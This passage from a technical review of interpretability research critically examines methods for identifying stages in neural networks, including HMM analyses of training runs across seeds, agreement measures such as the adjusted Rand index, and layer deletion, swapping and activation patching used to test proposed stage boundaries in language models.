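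$$\frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4} D_{\text{KL}}\left(T_i \,\|\, \hat T_i\right).$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The study ran the same analysis on untrained transformers, on the four most recent symbols without a network, and on shuffled or random sequences of states.

| Source of the states | Easy setting | Medium setting | Hard setting |
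|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.114 | 0.221 | 0.360 |
| Untrained network | 0.120 | 0.271 | 0.350 |
| Last four symbols | 1.032 | 0.964 | 0.779 |
| Shuffled states | 0.379 | 0.355 | 0.367 |
| Random states | 0.359 | 0.359 | 0.359 |

Training made a reliable difference only in the medium setting. In the easy setting, the untrained network did nearly as well as the trained one, although that setting would have looked like the clearest success if judged only against the shuffled and random controls. In the hard setting, the trained network did no better than random states.

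The study then tested whether the groups affected the network's predictions. In an experiment called state forcing, it replaced the activation at one position with the center of a chosen group. If the group stands for a hidden state, the network's prediction should move towards the symbols that this state produces. In the easy setting, the prediction's divergence from that target fell from 0.785 to 0.323 with the correct center and rose to 0.938 with the center of another group. In the medium setting, it fell from 0.385 to 0.188 with the correct center and rose slightly to 0.394 with a wrong one.

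In the hard setting, the correct center reduced the divergence by 43%, from 0.0393 to 0.0223. But a wrong center reduced it to 0.0228, so the benefit had almost nothing to do with which state the center represented. The wrong center is an important control because comparing the correct center only with the unaltered network would have made the result look like a success.

A group's center is an average that the network may never produce, so the study also copied in real activations from other sequences. In the easy setting, copying in an activation from the same group changed the output by 0.009, and copying in one from a different group changed it by 0.236. The gap between the two was 0.227 in the easy setting, 0.072 in the medium setting and 0.002 in the hard setting. The hard setting's gap was positive for all five seeds and statistically significant, but too small to support a description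 in terms of states.

The networks in the hard setting also predicted almost perfectly, so poor training does not explain the failure. The known answer describes the process that generated the data, and a network can predict that process well without having four separate states inside it. The best predictor tracks a belief, which is the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far. When symbols are informative, beliefs gather around a few points and four groups describe them reasonably well. Beliefs vary continuously when symbols are ambiguous, which makes any division into groups arbitrary, so four may be the wrong answer for the network in the hard setting.

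The study gave K-means the true number of states, 4, so it did not test whether an analyst could have found it. A useful follow-up would hide that number and use the scores described above to compare different values of $K$ with a continuous model of the belief. Four states should do well in the easy setting, but in the hard setting a sound procedure should choose the continuous model, even though the data came from four states.

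## Do the same stages appear in networks trained from different seeds?

Even a well-chosen number of stages may describe only one network. The best test of this is the HMM fitted to training runs, because researchers have applied the same unsupervised method to dozens of seeds. Its states are stages of learning, each covering a range of checkpoints, rather than stages of a forward pass.

### Mapping forty training runs

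Hu and colleagues compute 14 measures for each checkpoint, including the norm and variance of the weights and the spread of their singular values. They rescale each measure within each run to mean zero and standard deviation one. They then fit one HMM with Gaussian emissions to runs from many seeds, choosing the number of states by BIC on a held-out 20% of the runs. After decoding every run, they draw a map of the states, with an arrow from one state to another if at least one run makes that transition.

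The smooth CIFAR-100 runs gave a single chain of states, but runs of a one-layer transformer learning modular addition took different routes. The transformer had to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. Such networks often show grokking, in which they memorize the training examples and then, much later, learn the rule fairly suddenly. All 40 runs started in state 1 and reached a low loss in state 3. Some went there directly, others passed through state 2, and some went through state 5 and then state 2. The direct route was associated with the fastest learning. Hu and colleagues use the term "detour" for an optional state associated with slower learning.

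Changes to the training setup could remove or create these forks. With layer normalization and smaller batches, all the modular addition runs followed one path and learned about 30 times faster. Removing batch normalization and residual connections from the CIFAR-100 network created a fork at the first state of the map. Of 40 runs, 29 took a fast branch (about 3,500 steps to reach the accuracy threshold) and 12 took a slow one (about 7,300 steps), so at least one run took both.

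Some of the agreement between seeds comes from the method itself. One HMM describes all the runs, so a run can have a state of its own only if one of the HMM's states is used for that run alone. Rescaling each run separately also hides differences in size. If the weight norm doubles in one run and grows tenfold in another along a curve of the same shape, the two look identical after rescaling. Fitting each seed separately and comparing the results would be a stricter test.

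The number of states also depended on the method. For modular addition, selection by BIC gave six states with all 14 metrics but 15 with the weight norm alone. K-means, which doesn't account for time, gave 16, apparently the most that Hu and colleagues allowed.

The time a run spent in each state explained 98% of the variation in how long it took to learn modular addition. This is partly circular, because a slow run has to spend longer in whatever states precede success.

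### Fifty language models

Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) applied the method to language models in *PolyPythias*. They trained 45 new models and added five existing ones, for ten seeds at each of five sizes. Every run lasted 143,000 steps, with 154 checkpoints saved. They fitted a separate HMM for each size, all with five states, which was close to the BIC optimum at every size.

In 48 of the 50 runs, the states followed one another in a single chain. Seeds 3 and 4 of the largest model instead entered the third state early, never made the usual move to the fourth, and later returned to earlier states. These two runs also had sudden spikes in training loss and unusually low final accuracy. The HMM used only statistics of the weights, so the accuracy results are good evidence that its map reflects a real difference between networks.

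The next table gives the average step of each transition, in thousands, with the spread across seeds. The averages for the largest model leave out its two exceptional runs.

| Parameters | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 5 ± 0.7 | 38 ± 3.5 | 72 ± 2.2 | 108 ± 2.7 |
| 31 million | 7 ± 0.7 | 42 ± 2.6 | 69 ± 2.1 | 104 ± 2.0 |
| 70 million | 6 ± 0.6 | 28 ± 3.1 | 58 ± 3.3 | 94 ± 2.5 |
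| 160 million | 2 ± 0 | 18 ± 0.8 | 61 ± 1.5 | 100 ± 1.6 |
| 410 million | 18 ± 22.6 | 35 ± 24.1 | 73 ± 20.9 | 114 ± 4.9 |

(The paper's text puts the second and third transitions before step 10,000, which doesn't match these figures.)

Below 410 million parameters, the seeds agree closely, but the boundaries are suspiciously regular. The smallest model leaves its first state at step 5,000, with 138,000 steps left. Dividing those into four equal parts would put boundaries at 39,500, 74,000 and 108,500, and the HMM's boundaries are all within about 2,000 steps of these. A steady drift would produce the same pattern in every seed. The 70- and 160-million-parameter models have shorter early stages, which a drift that starts fast and then slows would also produce.

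All the runs also share a learning-rate schedule, which sets how far the weights can move at each step. The rate rises during a warm-up that ends at about step 2,000, then declines. In the 160-million-parameter model, every seed makes its first transition at step 2,000. The end of the warm-up is a plausible cause of this transition, but it cannot explain every first transition because models of other sizes make theirs later.

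*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found different phases in the same runs by comparing the predictions of five seeds per model size. Up to about step 16, the models gave almost every token the same probability. Their predictions then became much more alike until step 256, as the models learned word frequencies, and diverged until step 2,000, as they began to use context. After that, the larger models slowly became more alike again.

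Three of these four phases are over by step 2,000, when most of the HMM runs were still in their first state. One likely reason is checkpoint spacing. Fehlauer and colleagues used checkpoints at steps that roughly double each time, whereas 143 of the HMM's 154 checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart. Refitting the HMM to the doubling checkpoints would show how much its boundaries depend on spacing. The divergence phase also shows that networks can pass through the same stage while becoming less alike.

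### Leaving out one seed at a time

*Latent States in Neural Networks* (Guan, 2026) used seeds to help choose the number of states, which are periods in a dataset's history, not stages of learning. Guan divided nearly six years of Reddit posts into 35 consecutive windows and nearly 14 years of Yelp reviews into 56. For each window, Guan trained a small classifier from scratch with ten seeds, then arranged the trained weights in date order and fitted an HMM.

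The order of a network's hidden units is arbitrary, so Guan matched the units across seeds before reducing the weights to three principal components. Guan compared numbers of states by held-out likelihood, leaving out one seed at a time, and made the final choice using BIC. This gave 11 states for Reddit, where the held-out likelihood levelled off at 10 or 11, and 16 for Yelp, where it was still rising slightly. One of the 16 Yelp states was never used.

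Leaving one network out doesn't guard against extra states that fit something all the networks share, and the same is true of leaving out one of Fincham and colleagues' subjects. All ten networks trained on the same windows, so they drift together.

The final model also has many parameters relative to the data it is fitted to. Guan averaged the ten seeds before fitting it, which for Reddit leaves 35 points with three coordinates each, or 105 numbers. An 11-state model of this kind has 76 parameters. Because the seeds were averaged, Guan never compared the boundaries found in separate seeds.

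The states follow the dates exactly, but only because the HMM can only stay in its current state or advance to the next at each window. Guan could therefore test only the position of the boundaries, by checking whether a classifier does better on other windows from its own state than on windows from other states. On Reddit, its F1 score (a measure of accuracy that here gives every class equal weight) was 0.109 higher within states than across them. Cutting the timeline into 11 equal blocks gave an advantage of 0.104, or 95% of the HMM's. On Yelp, equal blocks gave 91% of the HMM's advantage.

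Guan reports that the HMM beats equal blocks with $p < 0.0001$. However, the null model for this test scatters windows among the states, and almost any unbroken division of the timeline would beat that. Shuffling the order of whole states, as Oetringer and colleagues did, would be fairer. Another comparison gives some evidence for the boundaries. Among pairs of windows equally far apart in time, pairs in the same state still did better than pairs in different states, by 0.027 on Reddit and 0.006 on Yelp.

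### Measuring agreement

When analysts fit seeds separately, the state numbers are arbitrary, so state 3 in one fit may correspond to state 1 in another. To match the states, analysts usually count the checkpoints that each pair has in common and choose the one-to-one pairing with the largest total overlap, which the Hungarian algorithm finds efficiently. If the states never recur, numbering them in order of appearance is enough.

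The adjusted Rand index (ARI) needs no pairing of labels. It considers every pair of checkpoints and asks whether both fits put the pair in the same stage. Let $P$ be the number of pairs, $A$ and $B$ the numbers that the first and second fits put together, and $S$ the number that both put together. Then

$$\text{ARI} = \frac{S - E}{\tfrac{1}{2}(A + B) - E}, \qquad E = \frac{AB}{P}.$$

$E$ is the expected value of $S$ when we shuffle the labels. The index is 1 for identical divisions and averages 0 for shuffled ones.

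Suppose a run has 12 checkpoints. One fit puts boundaries after checkpoints 4 and 8, and another puts them after 5 and 8. The first has three stages of four, so $A = 3 \times 6 = 18$. The second has stages of five, three and four, so $B = 10 + 3 + 6 = 19$. Both fits put checkpoints 1–4 in one stage, 6–8 in another and 9–12 in a third, so $S = 6 + 3 + 6 = 15$. With $P = 66$, $E$ is about 5.2 and the ARI is $9.8/13.3 = 0.74$.

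The baseline ARI for stages should be above zero, though. Zero is the expected ARI for shuffled labels, which are scattered over the run. Stages are unbroken stretches, and any two divisions into such stretches overlap a good deal. The second fit's two boundaries can be placed in 55 ways, with an average ARI of 0.38 against the first fit. Five of these placements have an ARI of at least 0.74.

A more direct measure is the share of boundaries in one fit that lie within some tolerance of a boundary in the other. In the example, one of the two boundaries matches exactly and the other is off by one checkpoint. Randomly placed boundaries would both match 16% of the time with a tolerance of one checkpoint and 44% of the time with a tolerance of two. An analyst should therefore fix the tolerance in advance and report the chance rate with the result.

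### Four kinds of repetition

The repetition that takes the least work is to run the fit again on the same data from a different random start. *Two dissociable axes of brain hierarchical dynamics* (2026), a study of brain recordings, fitted hidden Markov models with three to seven states from five random starts each. It chose five states because that number did well on both a likelihood-based score and the consistency of labels between starts.

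Sparse autoencoders trained on the same network can learn different features. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 of them on activations from the same layer of GPT-2. They counted a feature as recurring in another autoencoder if that autoencoder had a feature with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. On average, a feature recurred in about 75% of the other autoencoders, but many features recurred in almost all of them and a smaller group in hardly any. The unstable features still occupied much the same subspace in every run. Stages could behave similarly, with the exact boundary varying between fits but each fit showing a change in roughly the same place.

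Resampling the input texts tests whether a stage depends on the particular texts used. Zhang and colleagues found their wide intervals with a test of this kind. The HMMs of training runs have no texts to resample because they use metrics computed from the weights. The nearest equivalent is to change which checkpoints go into the HMM.

Only retraining can show whether a stage occurs in more than one network. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) describes five stages, with boundaries taken from one seed. The last stage is a collapse in accuracy, but only one or two of four other seeds ended in a collapse. In *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), by contrast, the stage boundaries differed only slightly between four seeds.

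A training seed usually fixes both the starting weights and the order of the data, so ordinary retraining doesn't show which of them matters. Van der Wal and colleagues also released six models with 160 million parameters that vary only the starting weights or only the data order. An HMM fitted to these models could separate the two effects.

In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) trained a transformer and two other kinds of network, Mamba and RWKV, on the same text in the same order, with six seeds each. The networks' predictions first followed single-word frequencies most closely, then the frequencies of two-word sequences, then those of longer ones. From step 80 onwards, the predictions had a correlation of at least 0.93 across seeds and architectures. Michaelov and colleagues defined these phases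 by comparing predictions with word counts, not by segmentation. The phases do not depend on anything specific to transformers, and may reflect the statistics of text more than the internal workings of any of these networks.

### Comparing networks of different depths

Models with different architectures often have different numbers of layers, so comparing their boundaries requires a common scale. The usual choice is relative depth, $x = \ell / L$, which matches layer 3 of a 12-layer model with layer 20 of an 80-layer one. On this scale, Zhang and colleagues' two boundaries in Llama-2-7B are at 31% and 72%, about 20 percentage points later than the average in their Qwen models.

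Relative depth assumes that stages stretch as a network gets deeper. A stage that always takes two layers would end at 17% of depth in a 12-layer model and at 2.5% in an 80-layer one, so it would look inconsistent even though it never changed. With models of several depths, the analyst can fit

$$\ell = a + bL$$

to the position of one boundary. If $a$ is near zero, the boundary scales with depth, and if $b$ is near zero, it stays at a fixed layer. The test is useless for boundaries that come from a formula in $L$, such as those of Pandey and colleagues. Resolution also limits the comparison, because one layer is 8% of a 12-layer network, and a tolerance of 5% would ask for more precision than the network has.

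Matching layers by content avoids having to choose a scale. The analyst pairs each layer of one network with the most similar layer of the other, while keeping the layers of both in order. But an alignment that can stretch and compress freely may line up boundaries that have little in common, so it needs the same random baselines as any other search.

### Reading agreement and disagreement

Disagreement between seeds may mean that the networks really differ. The two exceptional PolyPythias runs are a clear case, because their loss and accuracy were also unusual. The five BERT training runs that Hu and colleagues mapped are harder to interpret. The average weight at first moved one way in two runs and the other way in three, but it ended near the same value in all five. The split was not visible in the training loss, and nobody has shown that it affects what the models do.

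Stages may also differ between networks because the method finds different stages each time it is fitted, even to the same network. An analyst can first measure how well repeated fits to one network agree. If fits to different networks agree just as well, there is no evidence that the networks differ. If they agree less, the extra disagreement is due to retraining.

Agreement between seeds is just as ambiguous, because the runs in a typical comparison share the same architecture, learning-rate schedule and checkpoint spacing, and any of these can put a boundary in the same place each time. In PolyPythias, models trained from different seeds agreed most on multiple-choice questions at around step 1,000, when they were barely better than guessing. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the models were all choosing the same wrong answers by default.

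A shared artifact can look different in each seed. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) compared three seeds of Pythia-410M and found that they had none of their three strongest massive-activation channels in common. The layer where the massive activation first appears can also vary between seeds. A phase that depended on the massive activation would therefore recur in every seed with slightly different boundaries, as a real phase might. The CKA blocks in the ResNets also recurred at varying positions.

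Training more seeds in the same way cannot settle this, but changing something the runs share can. Lengthening the warm-up to 4,000 steps would show whether the first boundary of the 160-million-parameter model moves with the schedule. Running the HMM on smooth surrogates of each run would test for drift without new training. If the boundaries it finds there agree across seeds as well as those in the real runs do, the agreement between the real runs is not evidence of separate stages.

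## Deleting, swapping and patching layers around a stage boundary

Agreement between networks cannot show that any of them does something different before and after a boundary. Testing that requires interventions, which Lad and colleagues started from when they proposed four stages. The stages are detokenization (joining word fragments), feature engineering (building features of the context), prediction ensembling (turning features into candidate predictions) and residual sharpening (removing features that only add noise).

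### Removing and reordering layers

Lad and colleagues tested deleting and swapping on every layer of four GPT-2 and four Pythia models. Deleting a layer means skipping it, so the residual stream reaches the next layer unchanged. Swapping means running layer $\ell + 1$ before layer $\ell$. After each change, they measured how often the model's top prediction stayed the same over a million tokens of text. The 2025 revision of their paper covers 16 models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2 families, with 12 to 48 layers.

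Without any retraining, the models kept 72–95% of their top-prediction accuracy after a layer was deleted or swapped with its neighbour. This range evidently excludes the first layer, because deleting or swapping it was catastrophic in every model. The predictions then spread thinly over many tokens instead of settling on one wrong token. Swapping the last two layers had a similar effect in some models, though GPT-2 models mostly kept their predictions. In the middle of the network, swapping two neighbouring layers did less damage than deleting one.

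Other measurements helped to place the stages. Attention to nearby tokens is strongest in the early layers. Linear probes for the sense of an ambiguous word perform best around the middle. Prediction neurons, which are feed-forward units that raise the probability of particular tokens, begin to appear about halfway through the model and are densest roughly 85% of the way through. Suppression neurons, which lower the probability of particular tokens, outnumber prediction neurons in the last few layers. The revised paper still describes the boundaries between these stages as approximate.

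### Why a sensitivity profile does not locate a boundary

The deletion results separate the ends of the network from the middle, but the proposed boundary between feature engineering and prediction ensembling lies inside the robust middle, where the profile has little to mark it. Even the sensitive ends need not be separate stages. Imagine a network in which every layer does the same job, moving the residual stream part of the way towards the vector that gives the final prediction. If layer $\ell$ covers a fraction $a_\ell$ of the remaining distance, the distance left after all $L$ layers is

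$$D_L = D_0 \prod_{\ell=1}^{L} (1 - a_\ell).$$

Deleting layer $\ell$ divides the remaining distance by $1 - a_\ell$. If $a_\ell$ is 0.5 at the ends of the network and 0.1 in the middle, a deletion doubles the distance at the ends and increases it by only 11% in the middle. If $a_\ell$ changes gradually between those values, the effect of deletion across layers forms a smooth U with no boundary.

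Swapping layers would do nothing in this network, since the order of the factors does not affect their product. The damage from swapping the first two layers is therefore more informative than the damage from deleting the first, because it shows that their order matters. Lad and colleagues suggest that the first layer works as an extension of the token embedding.

Lad and colleagues' best evidence for a boundary in the middle of the network also comes from swaps. In Pythia 1.4B and GPT-2 XL, they compared what a layer adds to the residual stream after a swap with what the layers normally add. In the first half of the network, when a layer was moved one place earlier, its feed-forward part tended to add something similar to what the layer it replaced normally adds. This similarity dropped sharply about halfway through, and they interpret the drop as the boundary between feature engineering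 and prediction ensembling. They settled on this interpretation after seeing the curves for these two models, so it still needs to be tested on models they had not examined.

Another weakness of deletion is that it alters the input to every later layer at once. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) also tries a narrower intervention, which subtracts one layer's contribution from the input of a single later layer and recomputes only that layer. Repeating this for every pair gives a table of which layers depend on which, and a stage boundary should appear as a drop in dependence between layers on opposite sides of it. For Llama 3.1 8B, the study reports that the inner layers have more downstream influence than the outer ones. By contrast, Lad and colleagues found the output most sensitive to changes in the first and last layers, so a sensitivity profile's shape depends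 a good deal on what the analyst removes and measures.

### Patching before and after a predicted boundary

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* predicted a stage boundary with one method and tested it with another. The prediction came from TunedLens, a probe that converts each layer's activations into a ranking of tokens. On multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark, the predicted boundary is the first layer at which A, B, C and D are the four top-ranked tokens. The paper proposes that earlier layers collect the permitted answers and later layers choose among them.

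The study gave the model a sentence to label as positive or negative and saved the residual stream at the position where the answer would appear. It then ran the model on an MMLU question and copied the saved vector into the same layer and position. If the model has not collected its answer options by that layer, the remaining layers can still get the letters from the MMLU prompt. If it has, it should answer the MMLU question with "positive" or "negative".

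In the three models where the prediction held, early patches left the answer as a letter, and patches after the predicted layer changed it to a sentiment label. In Llama3-8B, the answer also changed to a sentiment label, but before the predicted layer. The study plots the percentage of answers at each layer that were letters, sentiment labels or anything else. The last category is a useful control because a patch that only broke the computation should produce other answers, not sentiment labels. The study describes no control for the size of the patch.

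Part of this switch would happen in any transformer. Patching before the first layer changes nothing if both prompts end in the same token. Patching after the last layer replaces the vector that the model converts into its answer, so the answer has to come from the sentiment task. The share of sentiment labels must therefore rise from near 0% to nearly 100% somewhere in between, even in a model without stages. Only the steepness and position of the rise can count as evidence for a stage boundary.

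The probe located the transition correctly in three of four models, which is encouraging. But the models usually finish collecting options within the first half of the network, so a simple guess such as "just before halfway" might do as well, and the study does not make that comparison. A harder test would use the transition layer that the probe predicts for each question, and check whether questions with earlier predicted transitions also switch earlier under patching.

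Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, call whole-layer deletion "non-specific" and instead use two interventions that they expect to work at different depths. Their prompts ask a model to add a number of months to a starting month, as in "Two months from January is". One intervention shifts the vector of the starting month towards another month. The other shifts the vector of the final token, "is", towards the one it has when the model is about to predict a different answer. In both cases the shift at layer $\ell$ is the difference between two averages,

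$$V_\ell(\alpha, \alpha') = \bar h_\ell(\alpha') - \bar h_\ell(\alpha).$$

Across 144 prompts, changing the starting month had a larger effect than changing the final token in roughly the first two thirds of the layers of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and a smaller effect in the last third. Haim and McNamee found the same pattern with days of the week and hours on a clock. Within each model, the layer where the final token began to have the larger effect differed between tasks by at most 2.5% of the model's depth.

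Two curves that cross are better evidence than one that falls, because a general loss of sensitivity would weaken both interventions together. But the interventions act on different tokens, so the crossing shows roughly when attention has carried the relevant information from the month to the final token, which every transformer that solves the task must do at some depth. The final-token shift is also weak in early layers partly because of the prompts. They all end in the same word, so before the first layer the two averages are equal and $V_\ell$ is zero, and it can grow only as information about the answer reaches that token.

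Haim and McNamee also tried changing only a vector's direction or only its length. Changing the final token's direction still worked in the late layers, while changing its length did almost nothing at any depth. This rules out length as the source of the late effect, but the imbalance remains because the early final-token vectors point in nearly the same direction. A separate measurement on Wikipedia text supports their boundary, since the angle between two tokens' vectors began to track the difference between the model's predictions at about the depth where the final-token intervention became effective.

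### Withholding the examples partway through

Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Chain-of-Thought*, looked for boundaries between the steps of a task. In one task, the model sees five examples in which a word becomes its capitalized antonym, such as "fast" becoming "Slow", and must do the same with a new word. They blocked attention to the examples from a chosen layer onward, and repeated this with later and later starting layers. If the model picks up both rules together, it should go straight from failing to answering correctly as the starting layer gets later. If it picks up the antonym rule first, it should give the antonym in lower case at some starting layers in between.

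The experiment used 500 prompts for each of 15 tasks in four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and was repeated with five seeds. As the start of the blocked stretch moved deeper into the network, the intermediate answer became common and was then replaced by the final one, so the two accuracy curves formed an X. Unlike the switch from letters to sentiment labels, this result is not guaranteed, because the intermediate answer does not have to appear.

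Gradual processing could also explain the X. Suppose evidence for both rules accumulates steadily from 0 to 1 over 32 layers, and the model needs 0.3 to apply the antonym rule and 0.6 to capitalize. Blocking attention to the examples from layer 15 onward would leave enough evidence for the first rule but not the second, even though no layer specializes in either. To distinguish separate stages from steady accumulation, the analyst could block attention during a window of layers and restore it afterwards. If the stages are separate, blocking layers 10–19 should remove capitalization but leave the antonym. If evidence accumulates steadily, blocking any window of the same length should do about the same damage.

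Yang and colleagues also tested whether the network stores the two rules separately. They averaged the final token's residual stream over 100 two-step prompts and patched the average into prompts for a single step, with no examples. The prompts for the test contained new words. They scored the result as

$$\text{strength} = \frac{\max_\ell A_{\text{patched}}(\ell) - A_{\text{none}}}{A_{\text{examples}} - A_{\text{none}}},$$

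where $A$ is accuracy on the single step. A strength of 1 means that the patch helped as much as real examples. Across six tasks in Llama-3.1-8B, the average strength was 0.66.

The average combines two different situations. In the task "choose the last country in a list and name its capital", the second step scored 0.98. But choosing the last item of a single-item list changes nothing, so a vector that carries the whole two-step rule would also get these prompts right. The antonym step of the capitalization task scored 0.92, and here the two-step rule would give "Slow" instead of the correct "slow". If the scoring distinguished capitals, this is much better evidence that some layer holds the first rule without the second. Taking the best layer for each step probably inflates the scores only slightly. With 500 prompts and a true accuracy of 20% at every layer, the best of 32 layers would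 exceed the true accuracy by about 4 percentage points. A bigger limitation is that strength does not record which layer gave the maximum, so it cannot locate a boundary.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they chose tasks with clearly different steps, which helps to produce a distinct X. They also tried 69 realistic prompts from a benchmark of complex instructions, masking only the constraints on the answer. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, compliance with formatting requirements rose sharply when masking began between layers 17 and 20, while compliance with content and tone requirements improved gradually. Compliance can therefore change abruptly for one instruction and gradually for another, even in the same model and prompt.

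### Boundaries that move with the input

In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) studied detokenization, the first of the four proposed stages, using words that a model can read either as one token or in pieces. They measured success by the cosine similarity between the last piece's vector and the intact word's vector, both taken near the end of the network. In Llama2-7B, the similarity was 0.91 for "po" + "or" and "poor", but only 0.48 for "err" + "or" and "error".

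The two splits share their last piece, so any difference in that piece's vector must come from the token before it. Busigin and Pinter copied activations from the successful split into the failed one and measured how much of the gap this closed, meaning how far the patched vector moved towards "poor". Their patches before layer 1 (counting from zero) had no effect. Copying only the attention output of layer 1 closed 53% of the gap on average over 6,409 pairs. As a control, they used ordinary two-word phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat", which need no joining. With a measure suited to both cases, the patch closed 50.8% of the gap for split words and 6.2% for phrases.

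They then copied the last token's entire residual stream, one layer at a time, for words they had split into two to six tokens. The patch closed 80% of the gap by layer 2 for two-token words and by layer 6 for six-token words. Going from two tokens to three added about three layers, and each further token added less than one. The differing token's distance from the last token also mattered. When two three-token splits differed only in the middle token, the patch reached 80% by layer 3, compared with layer 5 when they differed in the first.

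No single layer marks the end of detokenization for all these words. If an analyst puts the boundary after layer 2, six-token words are still far from complete when the next stage begins. Moving it to after layer 6 adds four layers to the detokenization stage, but two-token words are already mostly assembled by then. Averaging over a text with both kinds of word would show a gradual transition whose position depends on the mix. The exact layers also depend on the 80% cutoff. Every test word has a single-token form, so rare names and technical terms that lack one may behave differently.

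The boundary also varies between architectures. Across 12 models, the patch reached 80% within 1 to 5 layers in models that use rotary position encoding, which gives attention direct access to the distance between tokens. It took 5 to 10 layers in models that add a learned vector for each absolute position. Network size and depth did not explain this difference. Pythia models use rotary encoding and GPT-2 models use learned positions, so if the pattern holds for them, the first stage that Lad and colleagues describe should last longer in GPT-2.

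*Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) reports this kind of transition as a band of layers rather than a single layer. It studies how a model's yes-or-no answer influences its next answer, and patches the difference between "yes" and "no" into the first answer's token at 13 depths. An early patch reproduces the whole influence, but a late one does little because information about the answer has already passed to later tokens. The band runs from the last tested layer where patching produces at least 90% of the effect to the first later one where it produces at most 10%. The band's width shows whether the transition is abrupt, which a single layer number cannot show.

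### Designing a boundary test

A sound test needs a prediction made before the intervention. The analyst should state which layer is the boundary, what effect they expect the intervention to have on each side of it, and what result would count as a failure. If the boundary differs between inputs, the prediction should be a rule that gives the boundary layer for each one, such as that words with more tokens have a later boundary.

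The next requirement is to run the same intervention at layers away from the boundary. Let $e(\ell)$ be its effect at layer $\ell$, on a scale from 0 to 1, and compare the three layers on each side of a possible boundary after layer $b$:

$$J(b) = \frac{e(b+1) + e(b+2) + e(b+3)}{3} - \frac{e(b-2) + e(b-1) + e(b)}{3}.$$

If the effect grows steadily from 0 to 1 over 32 layers, $J$ is about 0.1 wherever we put $b$. If it jumps from 0 to 1 at a real boundary, $J$ is 1 there, 0.67 one layer away and zero three layers away. A smooth S-shaped curve gives a lower, broader peak. The height of the peak measures how abrupt the change is, and the analyst can compare its position with the predicted boundary. With 32 layers there are only 27 possible positions, so the analyst can try them all instead of a random sample. A random guess would pick the position with the highest $J$ one time in 27, but since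 many transitions occur near the middle, the prediction should also be closer to the peak than a guess of "halfway".

Perturbations must be equally large relative to the residual stream at every layer, or a change in their relative size can be mistaken for a change in function. The residual stream often grows with depth. Adding a vector of length 10 changes a stream of length 20 by half its length, but a stream of length 100 by only a tenth. Patching in a vector from another prompt has the same problem, because the distance between the two prompts' activations varies by layer. For the sentiment experiment, one control would be to patch from another MMLU question, scaled to move the activation as far as the sentiment patch does. The model should still answer with a letter, whichever layer is patched. Adding a random vector of the same length would show how much damage comes from size alone.

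*Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) applies similar standards to features that seem to respond to ungrammatical sentences. Removing these features must affect ungrammatical sentences more than removing random features does, and must leave well-formed sentences almost unchanged. Both results must hold in the same layer. Because the study tests every layer, it uses a corrected threshold of $p < 0.00025$.

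The test should use different inputs from those the analyst used to find the boundary. Otherwise, a quirk of those inputs could produce both the boundary and the effect. Yang and colleagues held out words in their patching experiment. For a boundary found in a similarity heatmap, testing on a different kind of text would be even better.

### Activations that the network never produces

Deleting a layer gives the next layer an input unlike those it received in training. The damage may come from this unfamiliar input rather than from the loss of the deleted layer's computation. A layer that writes a massive activation could look essential for this reason, since removing it changes the input to many later attention heads.

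*The Hydra Effect* (2023) compares four replacements for an activation: zero, the average over many inputs, random noise, and the activation from another randomly chosen input. It describes zero as usually unnatural unless the network was trained with layers randomly missing, and favors activations from other inputs because the network really produces them. Lad and colleagues used zero so that their deletions would be comparable with their swaps. Repeating the deletions with updates from other texts would show how much of the U-shaped profile depends on using zero.

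A real activation can still be unnatural in its new context, such as a sentiment vector patched into the middle of an MMLU question. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention push activations away from their normal distribution. It calls the shift harmless if it doesn't affect how the network works, and pernicious if it triggers behaviour the network wouldn't normally show. For a boundary test, the main danger is a shift that grows with depth. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) cites evidence that patching estimates include interaction effects, which grow with the distance between the original and patched activations. If that distance grows with depth, late patches could have different effects from early ones even if the layers around them work in the same way.

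One way to check is to measure how unusual each patched activation is. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, fits a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ to ordinary activations and computes the Mahalanobis distance

$$D = \sqrt{(a - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (a - \mu)}.$$

The formula flags an activation $a$ when the distance $D$ exceeds 2. That cutoff works for a single number but is too low for a long vector. In a $d$-dimensional normal distribution, a typical point has a distance of about $\sqrt{d}$, which is 28 for the 768 entries of GPT-2 Small, so the formula would flag almost every normal activation. A safer approach is to compute $D$ at each layer for ordinary activations not used in the fit, and report where the patched activation ranks among them. The analyst can then compare only patches that are about equally unusual.

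*reward-lens* also labels a flagged patch pernicious if its effect is at least a tenth of the original difference in output. Patching across a real boundary should have a large effect too, so effect size cannot distinguish a pernicious patch from a real boundary. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* tests detection methods more directly. It adds pathways to a real model that do nothing on the benchmark prompts, so the model's normal computation stays the same. Interventions that work only through the added pathways are therefore known, and the paper can score methods meant to detect them.

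### Pathways that stand in for each other

Redundancy causes the opposite error, where an analyst misses work that a layer does. If either of two layers can supply a feature, deleting one changes nothing, and an analyst who tests layers one at a time will conclude that neither matters. Lad and colleagues suggest that redundancy and self-repair, in which later layers correct for earlier damage, help make the middle of the network so robust. A flat sensitivity profile there could therefore be consistent with one stage, several stages or none.

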